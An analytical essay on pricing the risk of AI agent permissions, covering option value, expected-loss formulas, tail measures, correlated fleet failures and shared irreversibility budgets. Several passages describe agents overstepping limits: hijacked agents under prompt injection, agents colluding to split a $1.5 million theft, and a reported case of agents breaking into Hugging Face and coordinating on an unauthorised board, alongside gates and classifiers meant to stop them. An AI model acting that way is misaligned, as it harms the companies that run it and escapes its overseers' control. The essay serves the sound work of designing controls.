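Stages work best for faults that are fairly common and do little damage when they occur. They work badly for permission B, whose failures are so rare that a trial would almost certainly miss them. If one did occur during the trial, the company would learn about the risk by losing $10 million. The company has to learn about such a permission by inspecting the agent or testing it on copies instead.

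### *Pilot Early, Commit Late*

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the timing of AI projects. It models a company that can deploy an AI system now, run a pilot or wait. Full deployment brings immediate savings, but the company can't recover its cost, and the system captures only part of any later improvement in AI. A pilot costs less and brings no immediate savings, but staff learn things that make a later deployment more valuable, such as how to prepare data and evaluate results. If the company pilots or waits, it sees how far AI has advanced before it decides on full deployment.

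A pilot is better than waiting if it costs less than the value it is expected to add to the later decision. In one of Tewari's illustrations, today's AI has a level of 1 and next period's is expected to average 1.8. For a rigid system that captures 20 percent of the improvement, deploying now is worth −0.098, waiting is worth 0.014, and a pilot is worth 0.117 after subtracting its cost of 0.12. Waiting would be better than the pilot if the pilot cost more than about 0.22. For a flexible system that captures 80 percent of the improvement, deploying now is worth 0.358 and is the best option.

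Faster progress can therefore be a reason to delay. If AI will soon be much better and today's system can't use the improvements, the company may gain by waiting even though AI has become more valuable.

In the model, even a polished pilot has little value if the company learns nothing from it that still applies once a new AI model comes out. This is a concern for permissions too, because a good trial of last month's agent is weaker evidence about this month's agent.

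But the model gives little support for caution about dangerous actions. The company can't recover its spending on the system, but the agent never deletes or leaks anything. The pilot adds a known amount of skill and doesn't reveal a hidden fault, a simplification Tewari acknowledges. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates from real companies. Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI, and discloses that the firm may hold investments affected by the subject.

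### When waiting is worth little

The OECD chapter says that there is nothing to gain from waiting if it will bring no new information. In the agent example, the information has to be quite reliable for waiting to be worthwhile. Granting the permission now is better if there is more than about an 11 percent chance that the test won't be finished by July, or if the test misses more than about one faulty agent in eleven. A company that puts off a decision "until we know more" should be able to say what it expects to find out, and when.

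Refusing a permission can also have irreversible consequences. Suppose an agent finds a security hole in the customer database and asks to install an update that nobody can remove. The company could spend a week testing the update, but attackers might use the hole in the meantime, and nobody can take back stolen records. The OECD chapter describes a similar problem in climate policy, where spending on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, but so is some of the warming that happens during a delay. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that a delay can mean missing the opportunity.

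These costs count against waiting. In the database example, waiting is ahead by only $1,000, so if the delay adds more than that in expected losses, it is better to grant the permission now.

When people can choose how large an irreversible step to take, the prospect of better information doesn't always favour a smaller step today. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved that it always does when the step is all or nothing, as in the example of the valley.

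Epstein's condition concerns the benefit of making today's step slightly larger. Let *J*(*x*, π) be the best expected result after a first step of size *x*, when π is what people believe by the time they make their next decision. Better information makes those later beliefs more varied, because people will end up surer one way or the other. If the slope of *J* with respect to *x* is a concave function of π, this variation lowers the average benefit of a larger step, so people who expect better information should take a smaller first step. They should take a larger one if the slope is convex, and if it is neither, the answer depends on the details.

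One of Epstein's examples is a factory owner who must order machines before knowing the price of the product, but can hire workers afterwards. Expecting better information about the price before hiring can justify ordering more machines, because the owner can then staff them more sensibly. A company that buys agent software on a non-refundable contract might be in the same position if it can decide later how many people should supervise the agents.

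Economists disagree about how much these exceptions matter. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the usual result holds widely and that the true exceptions are special cases. They don't count Epstein's factory as an exception, because they measure caution by how much room a decision leaves for later choices, not simply by how small the first step is. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, conclude that the effect is usually ambiguous. In their version of the wilderness problem, the usual result may not hold when reversing the decision is costly but possible.

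The two sides agree about yes-or-no permissions whose effects nobody can undo. Their dispute matters more for questions such as how many records an agent may edit when restoring them is possible but expensive. Many permissions are like this, so a company can't assume that it should grant less because it expects to learn more. It has to compare the options with numbers, as in the tables above.

### Still an expected-value calculation

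Adding option value produces a rule that gives extra weight to irreversibility, and the extra requirement is justified. But a permanently lost dollar still counts the same as any other, and every figure in the database example is an ordinary expected value. The expected-loss rule gave the wrong answer because the only options compared were granting the permission now and never granting it, when testing first was better than both.

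The OECD chapter quotes the economist Myrick Freeman and his co-authors as saying that someone who knows how to plan a sequence of decisions has no reason to calculate quasi-option value. That person would compare granting the permission now, running a trial, waiting and refusing, and choose the option with the highest expected value. The separate term *V* is useful mainly to people who would otherwise treat the choice as a single yes or no.

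## A bank-loss formula applied to agents: when multiplying averages understates harm

In the customer-database example, the company knew the chance of a fault and the loss it would cause. Real companies have to estimate these numbers, often by splitting the expected loss into factors, estimating each separately and multiplying the results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) multiplies the probability of failure by the value exposed, by how much the agent may change without a human, and by the number of further steps before somebody catches the failure. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) multiplies probability, impact and exposure, and keeps reversibility as a separate input. Multiplying separate estimates can badly understate the average loss when the factors rise together, and even a correct average doesn't show how bad the worst cases are.

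### Failure, spread and severity

Srivastava and Sah use three factors:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure) × average severity, given harm

The middle factor is the chance that a failure gets through and does damage, which depends on how automated the system is. In their invented example, a lender's AI system handles 1,000 loan applications a month and fails on 3 percent of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. If 85 percent of failures get through, the expected loss per application is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275. If human reviewers let only 15 percent through, it falls to $225. Review therefore reduces the expected loss by $1.05 million a month, far more than the $100,000 it costs.

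The formula is exact if harm can only follow a failure. To compare the two set-ups, Srivastava and Sah also assume that the failure rate stays the same when the level of automation changes.

### What one disaster says about probability

Srivastava and Sah then apply the formula to Knight Capital, the trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes. They rate its automation at 0.9 out of 1, use the same 0.9 as the chance that a failure did harm, and put the firm's maximum exposure at $500 million. From

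$440 million = P(failure) × 0.9 × $500 million

they conclude that each software deployment had about a 98 percent chance of failing.

This is a mistake, because the left side should be the expected loss, and $440 million is what the firm actually lost in one day. The same reasoning would imply that any house that burned down had been nearly certain to burn. The equation also uses a maximum where it needs an average. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the American securities regulator, reports a loss of over $460 million, which would raise the calculated probability to an impossible 102 percent.

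To estimate the failure rate, we would need to know how many similar deployments went well. One such failure in 1,000 deployments would give an estimate of 0.1 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.003 to 0.6 percent.

Part of Srivastava and Sah's analysis holds at any failure rate. They assume that better oversight would have cut the middle factor from 0.9 to 0.15, which lowers the expected loss by 83 percent. But the saving in dollars depends on the failure rate. At 98 percent, oversight saves about $368 million per deployment, which easily justifies spending $1 million to $5 million a year on it. At 0.1 percent, it saves $375,000 per deployment, so a $5 million programme pays for itself only if the firm makes at least 14 deployments a year.

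The SEC order also suggests that Knight's three factors had a common cause. A technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and no procedure required anyone to check. Before the market opened, 97 automatic emails mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted. Old code on that server then turned 212 customer orders into millions, and no automatic limit stopped them as the positions grew. Weak controls made the failure more likely, let it spread and made it more expensive. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge part of this problem, noting that high automation may itself have discouraged testing.

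### The formula from bank lending

Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve but write for themselves, start from the formula banks use for loans:

expected loss = probability of default × share lost in a default × amount owed at default

For a $1 million loan with a 2 percent chance of default, of which the bank would recover 60 percent, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.4 × $1 million = $8,000. The version for agents is

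expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

Severity is the damage multiplied by the share of it that nobody recovers. Reach, called "blast radius" in the paper, is how many records, accounts or dollars the action can affect.

The comparison with lending is most useful for estimating reach. A borrower in trouble often draws on an unused credit line before defaulting, so a bank has to count money it hasn't yet lent. An agent's unused permissions count toward its reach in the same way. For example, the reach of Jer Crane's token for web domains included the ability to delete PocketOS's database.

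### More steps between reviews

Nagaraj and Lee calculate the probability of a harmful action from *h*, the chance that any one step is harmful, and *T*, the number of steps before somebody reviews the work:

1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

If *h* is 0.004, the probability of at least one harmful action is 4.7 percent for 12 steps and 9.2 percent for 24. In Nagaraj and Lee's formula, twice as many steps always give slightly less than twice the probability, although they write that doubling the steps more than doubles the risk when *h* is small. If the probability is *P* for *T* steps, it is 2*P* − *P*² for 2*T* steps, because a run with a harmful action in both halves counts only once. The expected number of harmful actions exactly doubles, from 0.048 to 0.096, and is the better measure if each one adds to the damage.

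Longer runs can still be disproportionately risky when early mistakes lead to later ones. If *h* rose to 0.008 for the last 12 steps, the probability for all 24 would be 13.5 percent, nearly three times the figure for 12. The formula with a constant *h* leaves out this effect, but assuming a higher *h* for later steps requires evidence that errors build up.

### When one attack raises every factor

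Suppose 3 percent of an agent's sessions involve an attack, such as hidden instructions in a customer's message. The attack makes harmful actions more likely, hides the damage until it is too late to repair, and gives the agent access to more accounts. The percentages below are close to those in Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, and the dollar amounts are invented.

| | Ordinary session | Session under attack | Average over all sessions |
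|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful action | 5% | 90% | 7.55% |
| Share of the damage that remains | 15% | 75% | 16.8% |
| Reach | $10,000 | $25,000 | $10,450 |
| Product of the three | $75 | $16,875 | $133 |

Multiplying the averages gives an expected loss of $133 per session. The true figure is

0.97 × $75 + 0.03 × $16,875 = $579

If each session brought a benefit of $200, a company that relied on the $133 figure would grant the permission and lose an average of $379 per session. The last column describes a session in which the agent is slightly under attack, which never happens.

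The company can get the right answer by calculating the loss for each situation and adding up the results, as above. It can also average the loss over only the sessions where harm occurred, which gives $7,669 here, and multiply that by the 7.55 percent chance of harm. Srivastava and Sah's formula uses this second method by definition, since its severity is an average "given harm". A company that took its severity figure from ordinary test sessions instead could understate the expected loss.

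Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 sessions of 12 steps each, with attacks in 3 percent of them. The true expected loss was $1,775, or 2.1 times the $838 they got by multiplying averages. One session in 1,000 lost more than $373,084, or 210 times the expected loss. Of the worst 1 percent of sessions, 98 percent involved attacks.

Nagaraj and Lee chose these parameters as illustrations and warn against reading them as forecasts. The 98 percent is nearly an assumption. They made attacked sessions far more harmful than others and three times as common as the worst 1 percent, so attacked sessions were bound to make up most of that 1 percent. The simulation shows that plausible-looking inputs can produce a large error, but not how large the error is for any real agent.

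An error of 2.1 times is smaller than the uncertainty common even in mature risk assessments, which the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) puts at a factor of 3 to 10. But errors from dependence can put permissions in the wrong order, because they are largest for the permissions that outsiders can exploit. For example, an agent that attackers can't reach, with an expected loss of $200 in every session, would look worse than the agent in the table, which has an estimated loss of $133 but a true expected loss of $579.

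Terrorism researchers had the same argument years earlier, about a formula that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence. Cox (2008) criticised it for ignoring correlations between the factors, and Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, pointed out that those correlations can reverse its rankings. The National Research Council found the formula well suited to floods and earthquakes but "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. Attackers, unlike floods, may look for the weakest point. If a company decides that nobody attacks its invoice agent and stops reviewing small invoices, it may attract the fraud it had judged unlikely. Treating each situation separately corrects for correlation, but the company can't use it to predict how attackers will react to its decision.

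### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks treat expected loss as an ordinary cost of lending and hold capital against losses far above it. A company can similarly set a limit on extreme losses from an agent, using one of two measures. Value at risk at the 5 percent level is the loss that the company exceeds in no more than 5 percent of years. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 5 percent of years.

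For example, suppose each of two permissions has a 4 percent chance per year of losing $100,000, and their failures are independent.

| Worst 5 percent of years | One permission | Two permissions, measured separately and added | Two permissions, measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Expected shortfall | $80,000 | $160,000 | $103,200 |

Each permission alone has a value at risk of zero because it costs nothing in 96 percent of years. With two independent permissions, the chance of at least one failure is 7.84 percent, so value at risk rises to $100,000. A manager who checked each permission separately would see no risk, and one who compared the totals would conclude that spreading activity over both permissions had created the risk.

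Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori prove in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* that expected shortfall never has this flaw. In the worst 5 percent of years for the two permissions together, the first permission's average loss can't be higher than in its own worst 5 percent, because no other 5 percent of years has a higher average. The same is true of the second permission. The combined expected shortfall is therefore never larger than the sum of the separate ones. It equals the sum when the same years are the worst for both, so combining permissions that always fail together doesn't reduce the total.

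Acerbi and colleagues also observe that value at risk is the smallest loss among the worst cases. It can show no risk for someone who usually earns a little and very rarely loses a fortune, a pattern that matches permission B. The Basel Committee (2016), which sets international banking standards, replaced value at risk with expected shortfall in its rules for trading losses to capture tail risk.

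A tail limit has to name a period as well as a share of outcomes. For a single use, expected shortfall in the worst 1 percent is $1,000 for both permission A and permission B, because the whole expected loss of $10 falls within that 1 percent. Over a year of 1,000 uses a day, with independent failures, they look very different:

| One year | Permission A | Permission B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $3.65 million | $3.65 million |
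| Value at risk, worst 1 percent | about $3.79 million | $20 million |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1 percent | about $3.81 million | about $26.8 million |

A company that limits its yearly expected shortfall to $5 million would grant A and refuse B. Like expected utility, this rule puts extra weight on large losses whether or not they are permanent.

### When the average itself is unreliable

Expected loss and expected shortfall are both averages, and for some kinds of loss the average is very hard to estimate. In a heavy-tailed distribution, huge losses are rare but still frequent enough to make up most of the total. The standard model is a power law, in which the chance of a loss larger than *x* is roughly proportional to 1/*x*^α. If α is 1, a loss ten times as large is a tenth as likely, so losses in the millions add as much to the average as losses in the thousands. The average is infinite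 when α is 1 or less.

Such low values do occur in data on business losses. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, cite estimates of 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' losses from errors, fraud and similar failures, and 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents. No company can lose an infinite amount, so the true average is finite, but it then depends on the largest loss that could happen. Suppose losses start at $10,000 and α is 0.7:

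| Largest possible loss | Average loss |
|---|---|
| $1 million | about $109,000 |
| $100 million | about $505,000 |
| $1 billion | about $1.03 million |

Past losses are a poor guide here because the few events that dominate the average have usually not happened yet. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) estimates that the true average number of victims in large armed conflicts is three to four times the average in the historical record, and that 96 percent of these conflicts have fewer victims than the true average. A company relying only on its own agents' past failures could underestimate *L* in the same way. Expected shortfall is even harder to estimate from past losses because it averages only the largest ones. Value at risk has other faults, but it is easier to estimate.

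Nobody has enough data to say whether losses from AI agents are this heavy-tailed. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* collects 31 public events to judge plausible loss sizes, from coding failures in the tens of thousands of dollars to Knight's $460 million, but none is an insurance claim about an AI agent. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue that the worst incidents are becoming more severe, and contrast a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 with lawsuits over deaths in 2025. That is weak evidence of a heavier tail, because AI use grew enormously over the same years, and more use produces worse extremes even if each use is no more dangerous.

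A hard cap on losses limits the damage and makes the average loss easier to estimate. In the table, a payment limit that lowers the largest possible loss from $1 billion to $1 million cuts the average by about 90 percent, and the company no longer has to guess how likely a billion-dollar loss is. Where no cap is possible, a company can run a stress test to check whether it would survive a specific severe but plausible event, such as an agent deleting the live database and every backup in the same account. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, requires no probability for such a scenario and doesn't accept a low expected loss as a substitute for the test.

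### Can review replace prevention?

In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the company wants to keep its financial loss in the worst 1 percent of sessions below $2,500. With enough review and recovery, value at risk falls below that limit, but expected shortfall, the average loss in those worst sessions, never does. A few irreversible transfers, typically of about $80,000 each, still get through and keep that average high.

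Their theorem generalises this result. Suppose irreversible losses of at least θ happen in a share *p* of sessions, and the company looks at the worst share *s*. If *p* is smaller than *s*, no amount of review or recovery can bring expected shortfall below

θ × *p* / *s*

In their example, θ is $50,000, *p* is about 0.59 percent under the worst attack they consider, and *s* is 1 percent. Sessions with irreversible losses therefore make up about 59 percent of the worst 1 percent of sessions, so expected shortfall is at least about $30,000. The simulated value is about $148,000, because most of the transfers are well above $50,000. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the company has to make such transfers impossible for the agent.

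The proof assumes that neither recovery nor review affects irreversible losses. This is true of recovery by definition, but whether it is true of review depends on the system, and often it isn't. Reviewing a log of yesterday's payments can't stop them, but a gate that holds each payment until someone approves it can. Claude Code's classifier similarly blocks dangerous commands before they run. The theorem's conclusion about review follows almost immediately from the assumption that review can't stop these actions.

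Nagaraj and Lee aren't consistent about this assumption. In their simulation, a reviewer has a 90 percent chance of blocking any harmful action, including an irreversible transfer. In their design advice, they count sending an irreversible action to a separate system with its own authorisation as prevention, though many companies would call that review. They also acknowledge that if review blocks a share *q* of these actions, the minimum falls to (1 − *q*) times its former value, and prevention becomes partly replaceable.

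To bring the expected shortfall from $148,000 to below $2,500, such a gate would have to block more than 98 percent of the irreversible transfers, even if nothing else went wrong. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study with professional testers. A gate with that block rate would leave an expected shortfall of about $16,000. So review could in principle replace prevention in this example, but existing gates probably aren't accurate enough. Volume is also a problem. In the simulation, review alone lets through an irreversible transfer in about 6.6 of every 10,000 sessions, which means about 660 such sessions for a company that runs a million a year.

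The theorem leaves out the benefit lost when an action is prevented. A company that uses an agent to pay suppliers can't ban every irreversible payment. It could have its payment software cap them at $4,000 per session, and the same failure rate would then add at most $2,360 to expected shortfall. That meets the limit, and the agent can still pay most bills.

Knight's controls show how much the timing of a check matters. The firm's main risk monitor recorded positions only after trades went through, and relied on people to notice a problem. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The SEC found that the firm lacked adequate controls just before orders reached the market, where an automatic check could have stopped most of them.

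## Fifty purchasing agents and one price alert: failures that happen together

Suppose 1,000 companies use the same agent, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of losing $10,000 through it. The expected total loss is $10,000 a year. If the failures are independent, there are no more than two in most years, and the chance of losing $70,000 or more in total is about 1 in 12,000. If a shared fault causes all the agents to fail together or not at all, the companies lose nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and $10 million in the other. As with permission A, the expected loss is the same in both cases.

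### Who should care

A company with one of these agents has little reason to care whether the others fail at the same time, because its own chance of losing $10,000 is 1 in 1,000 either way.

A company should care about shared failures if it would need outside help to recover. Railway restored PocketOS's database, but it might not have managed that for 1,000 customers on the same day. When help is scarce, more of the damage becomes permanent, so a shared failure raises the residual loss, *L*, and we should include that increase even under the expected-loss rule.

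A vendor that must compensate its customers has more at stake, because with $1 million in the bank it can pay for 100 failures but not 1,000. An insurer that covers many of the customers, or a single company that runs all 1,000 agents itself, has the same problem.

The public should care about simultaneous failures when businesses normally serve as backups for one another. If one pharmacy's ordering agent fails, patients can go to another pharmacy, but that doesn't help if every pharmacy's agent fails in the same week. Even if each pharmacy applies the expected-loss rule correctly to its own agent, together they could cause a shortage that none of them included in its calculation.

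Most real failures are neither fully independent nor fully shared. If σ is the standard deviation of one agent's loss and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' losses, the standard deviation of the total for *n* agents is

σ × √(*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ))

In the example, σ is about $316. For 1,000 agents, the standard deviation of the total is about $10,000 with no correlation and $316,000 with perfect correlation. With this many agents, a correlation of only 0.1 raises it to about $100,000, ten times the independent figure.

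### How the irreversibility budget works

Mohammadi and Laurent Bindschaedler, who study computer systems, propose handling this with a shared account they call an irreversibility budget. Their example is the company with fifty purchasing agents. Each agent buys for one product line and may place orders of up to $50,000. The company will accept up to $250,000 of exposure a day, meaning spending it couldn't get back.

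Suppose one agent tries to order $20,000 of parts. Software that the agent can't change first identifies the type of action from the tool and the request. It ignores any label the agent supplies, so a hijacked agent can't pass off a final payment as refundable. If the software doesn't recognise the action, it applies the most expensive category that fits.

The software then charges the order for its residual loss. In the simulation, the company recovers 75 percent of an order's price on average, but the charge assumes a bad case, worse than 95 percent of outcomes. That comes to 52 percent of the price, or $10,400 for this order. (The charge is the value at risk of a single order.)

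Next, the software checks three accounts: the agent's own, its workflow's and the whole company's. If the company's account stands at $235,000, the order would bring it to $245,400, which is under the limit. The software reserves the $10,400 before the order goes out, so that two agents can't both claim the same room under the limit. It makes the charge final when the order goes through, or releases the reserved amount if somebody cancels.

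A minute later, another agent proposes an identical order. This would bring the account to $255,800, so the software refuses it or passes it to a person. If the person approves, the software records the order in a separate account for exceptions and leaves the ordinary limit unchanged. A smaller order of $8,000, with a charge of $4,160, would still fit within the limit.

The two $20,000 orders have the same benefit, the same chance of being a mistake and the same residual loss, so the expected-loss rule would allow both or neither. The budget allows one and blocks the other because of what the rest of the fleet has already done.

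### What happened in the simulation

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated a day on which a price alert briefly makes every agent a hundred times more likely to buy. With their settings, the fifty agents would place about 125 orders during the alert and about 24 in the rest of the day.

With only the individual limits, every order followed the rules, but the company's exposure exceeded $250,000 in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times that amount. With the shared budget, exposure never exceeded $250,000 and averaged 0.48 times that amount. The 0.48 follows almost directly from the charge, because a full account holds about $481,000 of orders and the company fails to recover a quarter of that on average, or about $120,000.

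Mohammadi and Bindschaedler then changed the number of agents while keeping the overall limit at $250,000. Under individual limits, exposure was within the overall limit with ten agents, but reached 9.7 times that limit with 200 and 48 times with 1,000. Under the budget, exposure stayed near 0.48 times the overall limit throughout.

The figure of 48 overstates the danger of shared triggers. Exposure grew in proportion to the number of agents, as expected when each agent keeps its own allowance. By my calculation from the paper's settings, the ordinary purchases of 1,000 agents would exceed the limit about eight times over even without an alert. So the alert explains most of the excess, but part of it comes from using twenty times as many agents without raising the limit.

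Dividing the limit among the agents wouldn't work well either. Each of the fifty agents would get $5,000, less than the $7,800 charge for a typical $15,000 order. Most agents couldn't buy anything, even on days when the others bought nothing.

It is also too late to stop the fleet after losses appear. In a test of a circuit breaker that halts all buying once the observed loss reaches the limit, exposure ended at 1.03 times the limit when losses were reported immediately, and at 2.2 times when they were reported after a delay as long as the alert itself.

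The budget also worked fairly well against theft. In another test, colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces small enough to pass the individual limits. All of it got through those limits, while the budget let through $459,000. Adding a rule that no agent may use more than 5 percent of the budget reduced this to $200,000.

### The useful work it refuses

The shared budget allowed every routine order before the alert but only 14 percent of the orders during it. Once the account was full, routine orders later in the day also had to wait for the next day's budget.

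Some of these drawbacks are avoidable. When a person could approve up to fifty exceptions a day, 93 percent of the later orders went through, but this added $75,000 of exposure that somebody had knowingly accepted. Sub-budgets also help. When one workflow went wrong and used up the shared account, another workflow completed only 48 percent of its work, but this rose to 89 percent when no workflow could take more than 60 percent of the total. Doubling the budget also let more purchases through, but exposure then exceeded the company's tolerance in up to a third of runs.

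The simulation doesn't put a value on the refused purchases, and it counts every order as exposure whether or not the order was a mistake. Suppose the agents want to buy $2 million of parts after the alert. If the alert is genuine, buying now saves $100,000. If it is false, the company has to get out of the orders and loses $500,000. When 1 alert in 50 is false, the expected saving is $98,000 and the expected loss is $10,000, so under the expected-loss rule the company should buy everything, for a net expected gain of $88,000. With a budget that allowed only 14 percent of the orders, it would give up about $76,000 of that gain.

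For a company worth $600,000, that is probably a good trade, because the orders are either all correct or all mistaken, and a false alert would nearly bankrupt it. A company worth $100 million should buy the parts. The budget therefore has to depend on how much the company can afford to lose, as with expected utility. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that a business's tolerance for loss doesn't translate directly into a budget.

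### When the budget fails

The budget limits total charges, so it limits losses only if the charges are right. When the researchers set every charge at half its proper value, exposure exceeded the limit in 32 percent of runs, and nothing in the account showed it. When they set charges four times too high, the fleet completed only 5 percent of the value it proposed. A company would quickly notice charges that were too high, so it makes sense to err on the high side when the right charge is uncertain.

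A more serious failure occurs when the event that makes all the agents buy also makes the purchases harder to undo. This is quite plausible, since a supplier that would take back one order may refuse to take back a hundred. The researchers lowered the average recovery from 75 to 25 percent during the alert, and exposure exceeded the limit in 59 percent of runs while the account still showed it as safe.

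This happens when orders placed during the alert make up more than about 54 percent of spending. A full account assumes that the company fails to recover 52 percent of its spending. The actual figure is 25 percent for ordinary orders and 75 percent for those placed during the alert, so the average passes 52 percent once the alert orders exceed that 54 percent share.

Raising the charges during an alert fixes this only if the software detects the alert almost immediately. When detection took a tenth of the alert's length, 39 percent of runs still exceeded the limit, and a delay twice as long was no better than never detecting the alert.

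A cruder solution is to count every order against the account at its full price. The company can't lose more than it paid, so its losses stay within the limit however little it recovers. But the account then has room for only $250,000 of orders instead of $481,000. Giving up about half the purchases may be worth it for a company that has no idea how much it would recover in a crisis.

### Do agents really act alike?

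All of this assumes that agents respond to the same event in the same way. To check this, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from the customer-service tasks of τ-bench and the hijacking tests of AgentDojo. In the AgentDojo runs, agents working on different tasks encountered the same planted instruction. On average, 84 percent of the agents that encountered a given instruction took the same type of external action. The lowest share for any of the 35 instructions was 48 percent.

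This is good evidence that agents with shared inputs take similar actions, but 84 percent is probably not the share that attackers hijacked. The analysis sorted actions into broad types such as paying, sending and deleting, so it may have counted agents whose own tasks involved sending a message. Attackers rarely achieved their goal in the AgentDojo runs that Waghmare and Sufi replayed. The τ-bench result has a similar limitation, because agents that receive the same task usually take the same action, as they should if the action is right.

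Studies of forecasting come closer to measuring shared mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had agents answer 50 yes-or-no questions and found a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents on the same model. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

For ten agents, this gives about 1.4. A hundred agents would give less than 1.5, because the result can't exceed 1/ρ. In the experiment, a market of ten honest agents was right 67.6 percent of the time and a single agent 70.2 percent. The difference is within the margin of error, but the other nine agents clearly didn't add much.

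The obvious remedy is to use models from different companies. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) recommends this in describing an investment system with 21 agents that each build a portfolio by a different method. It warns that if all the agents use one model, the apparent variety may amount to "a single hidden bet". It also suggests adding ordinary optimisation programs that don't use a language model.

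But different models also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. The paper suggests that overlapping training data and similar training methods may be responsible. The models are older, and some had probably seen some of the answers in training.

These two studies don't show that rival models are more alike than copies of one model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* measured how far each probability was from the outcome, and such errors are correlated even among excellent forecasters. If two forecasters both correctly give rain a 30 percent chance, their errors will be identical whether or not it rains. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo (2026) argues more generally that any claim of excessive agreement depends on how much agreement would be expected from independent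 models, and on which models and questions the researcher chose.

For deciding permissions, the useful number would be the correlation between agents' serious mistakes on the same kind of action, such as two purchasing agents both trusting a false price alert. Forecasting studies don't measure this correlation, but they are a good reason not to assume it is close to zero.

### Why more agents don't dilute a shared fault

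A company might hope that a large fleet is safer because the agents' mistakes average out. Nagaraj and Lee prove that this works only for the independent part of the risk. In their model, each agent's loss is the sum of a shared part and a part of its own. The shared part is zero unless a common fault occurs, which has probability *p* and costs *M* per agent on average. The agent's own part averages μ. As the fleet grows, the expected shortfall per agent in the worst share *s* of outcomes approaches

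*M* × *p* / *s* + μ

provided that *p* is no larger than *s*. The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula. The independent parts have averaged out to μ, but when the common fault occurs, it hits everybody.

The 1,000 companies from the start of this section show the difference. Here is the average loss per agent in the worst 1 percent of years:

| Number of agents | Independent failures | One shared fault |
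|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1,000 | about $44 | $1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about $11 | $1,000 |

The figure falls towards the expected loss of $10 if the agents fail independently, but it stays at $1,000 if they share a fault, so the total then grows in proportion to the number of agents.

The proof is short because its conclusion is close to its assumption that one fault can affect every agent. The result is a useful warning against treating a large fleet as a diversified one, but a company can't use it to estimate how likely such a fault is.

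In Nagaraj and Lee's similar result for irreversible harm, the company can lower the minimum only by preventing the action or by reducing the share of agents that the fault can reach. Moving half the fleet to a second model seems to reduce that share, but their formula assumes that the agents outside the fault's reach have no shared fault of their own, and the agents on the second model probably have one.

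If each of two models has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fault, and neither fault affects the other model, the main risk is a $5 million loss, which is twice as likely as the $10 million loss would be with one model. Both models could still fail in the same year, but the chance of that is 1 in 1,000,000. Expected shortfall in the worst 1 percent of years stays at $1,000 per agent, but in the worst 0.1 percent it falls from $10,000 to $5,000. A second vendor is therefore valuable to a company that could survive losing $5 million but not $10 million, and much less valuable to one that could survive either loss.

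### Failures that spread between agents

Agents can also fail together because a compromise spreads from one to another. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's models, the spread depends on the average number of agents each agent can reach, multiplied by the chance that a compromise passes along any one connection. If every agent can reach ten others and the chance is 5 percent, each compromised agent infects 0.5 others on average, and a typical outbreak stops after about two agents. At 20 percent, each infects two on average, and an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 80 percent of the fleet.

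Dividing the fleet into ten isolated groups would limit that outbreak to about 8 percent, unless an attacker gets into several groups at once. Isolation must also block communication channels that nobody planned. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August that many of those agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

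Agents can create a shared risk even when they don't share a model or a fault. Nagaraj and Lee consider agents that copy one another more in a crisis. Suppose each agent causes $10 of harm on average by itself, and in a crisis it adds 90 percent of the other agents' average harm. The average harm per agent, *x*, then satisfies *x* = 10 + 0.9*x*, so it rises to $100 across the whole fleet at once. Buying from several vendors doesn't prevent this, because the agents still share the crisis and the habit of copying each other.

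### What insurers do about it

An insurer may decide whether to offer a policy at all based on whether failures are independent or share a cause. Suppose it covers the 1,000 companies and wants to be able to pay every claim in 99.95 percent of years. It needs about $60,000 in reserve if failures are independent and $10 million if they share one cause. If investors want 8 percent a year for providing that money, the reserve costs about $5 per policy in the first case and $800 in the second. Expected claims add $10 in both cases, so the premium is about $15 if failures are independent and $810 if they share a cause.

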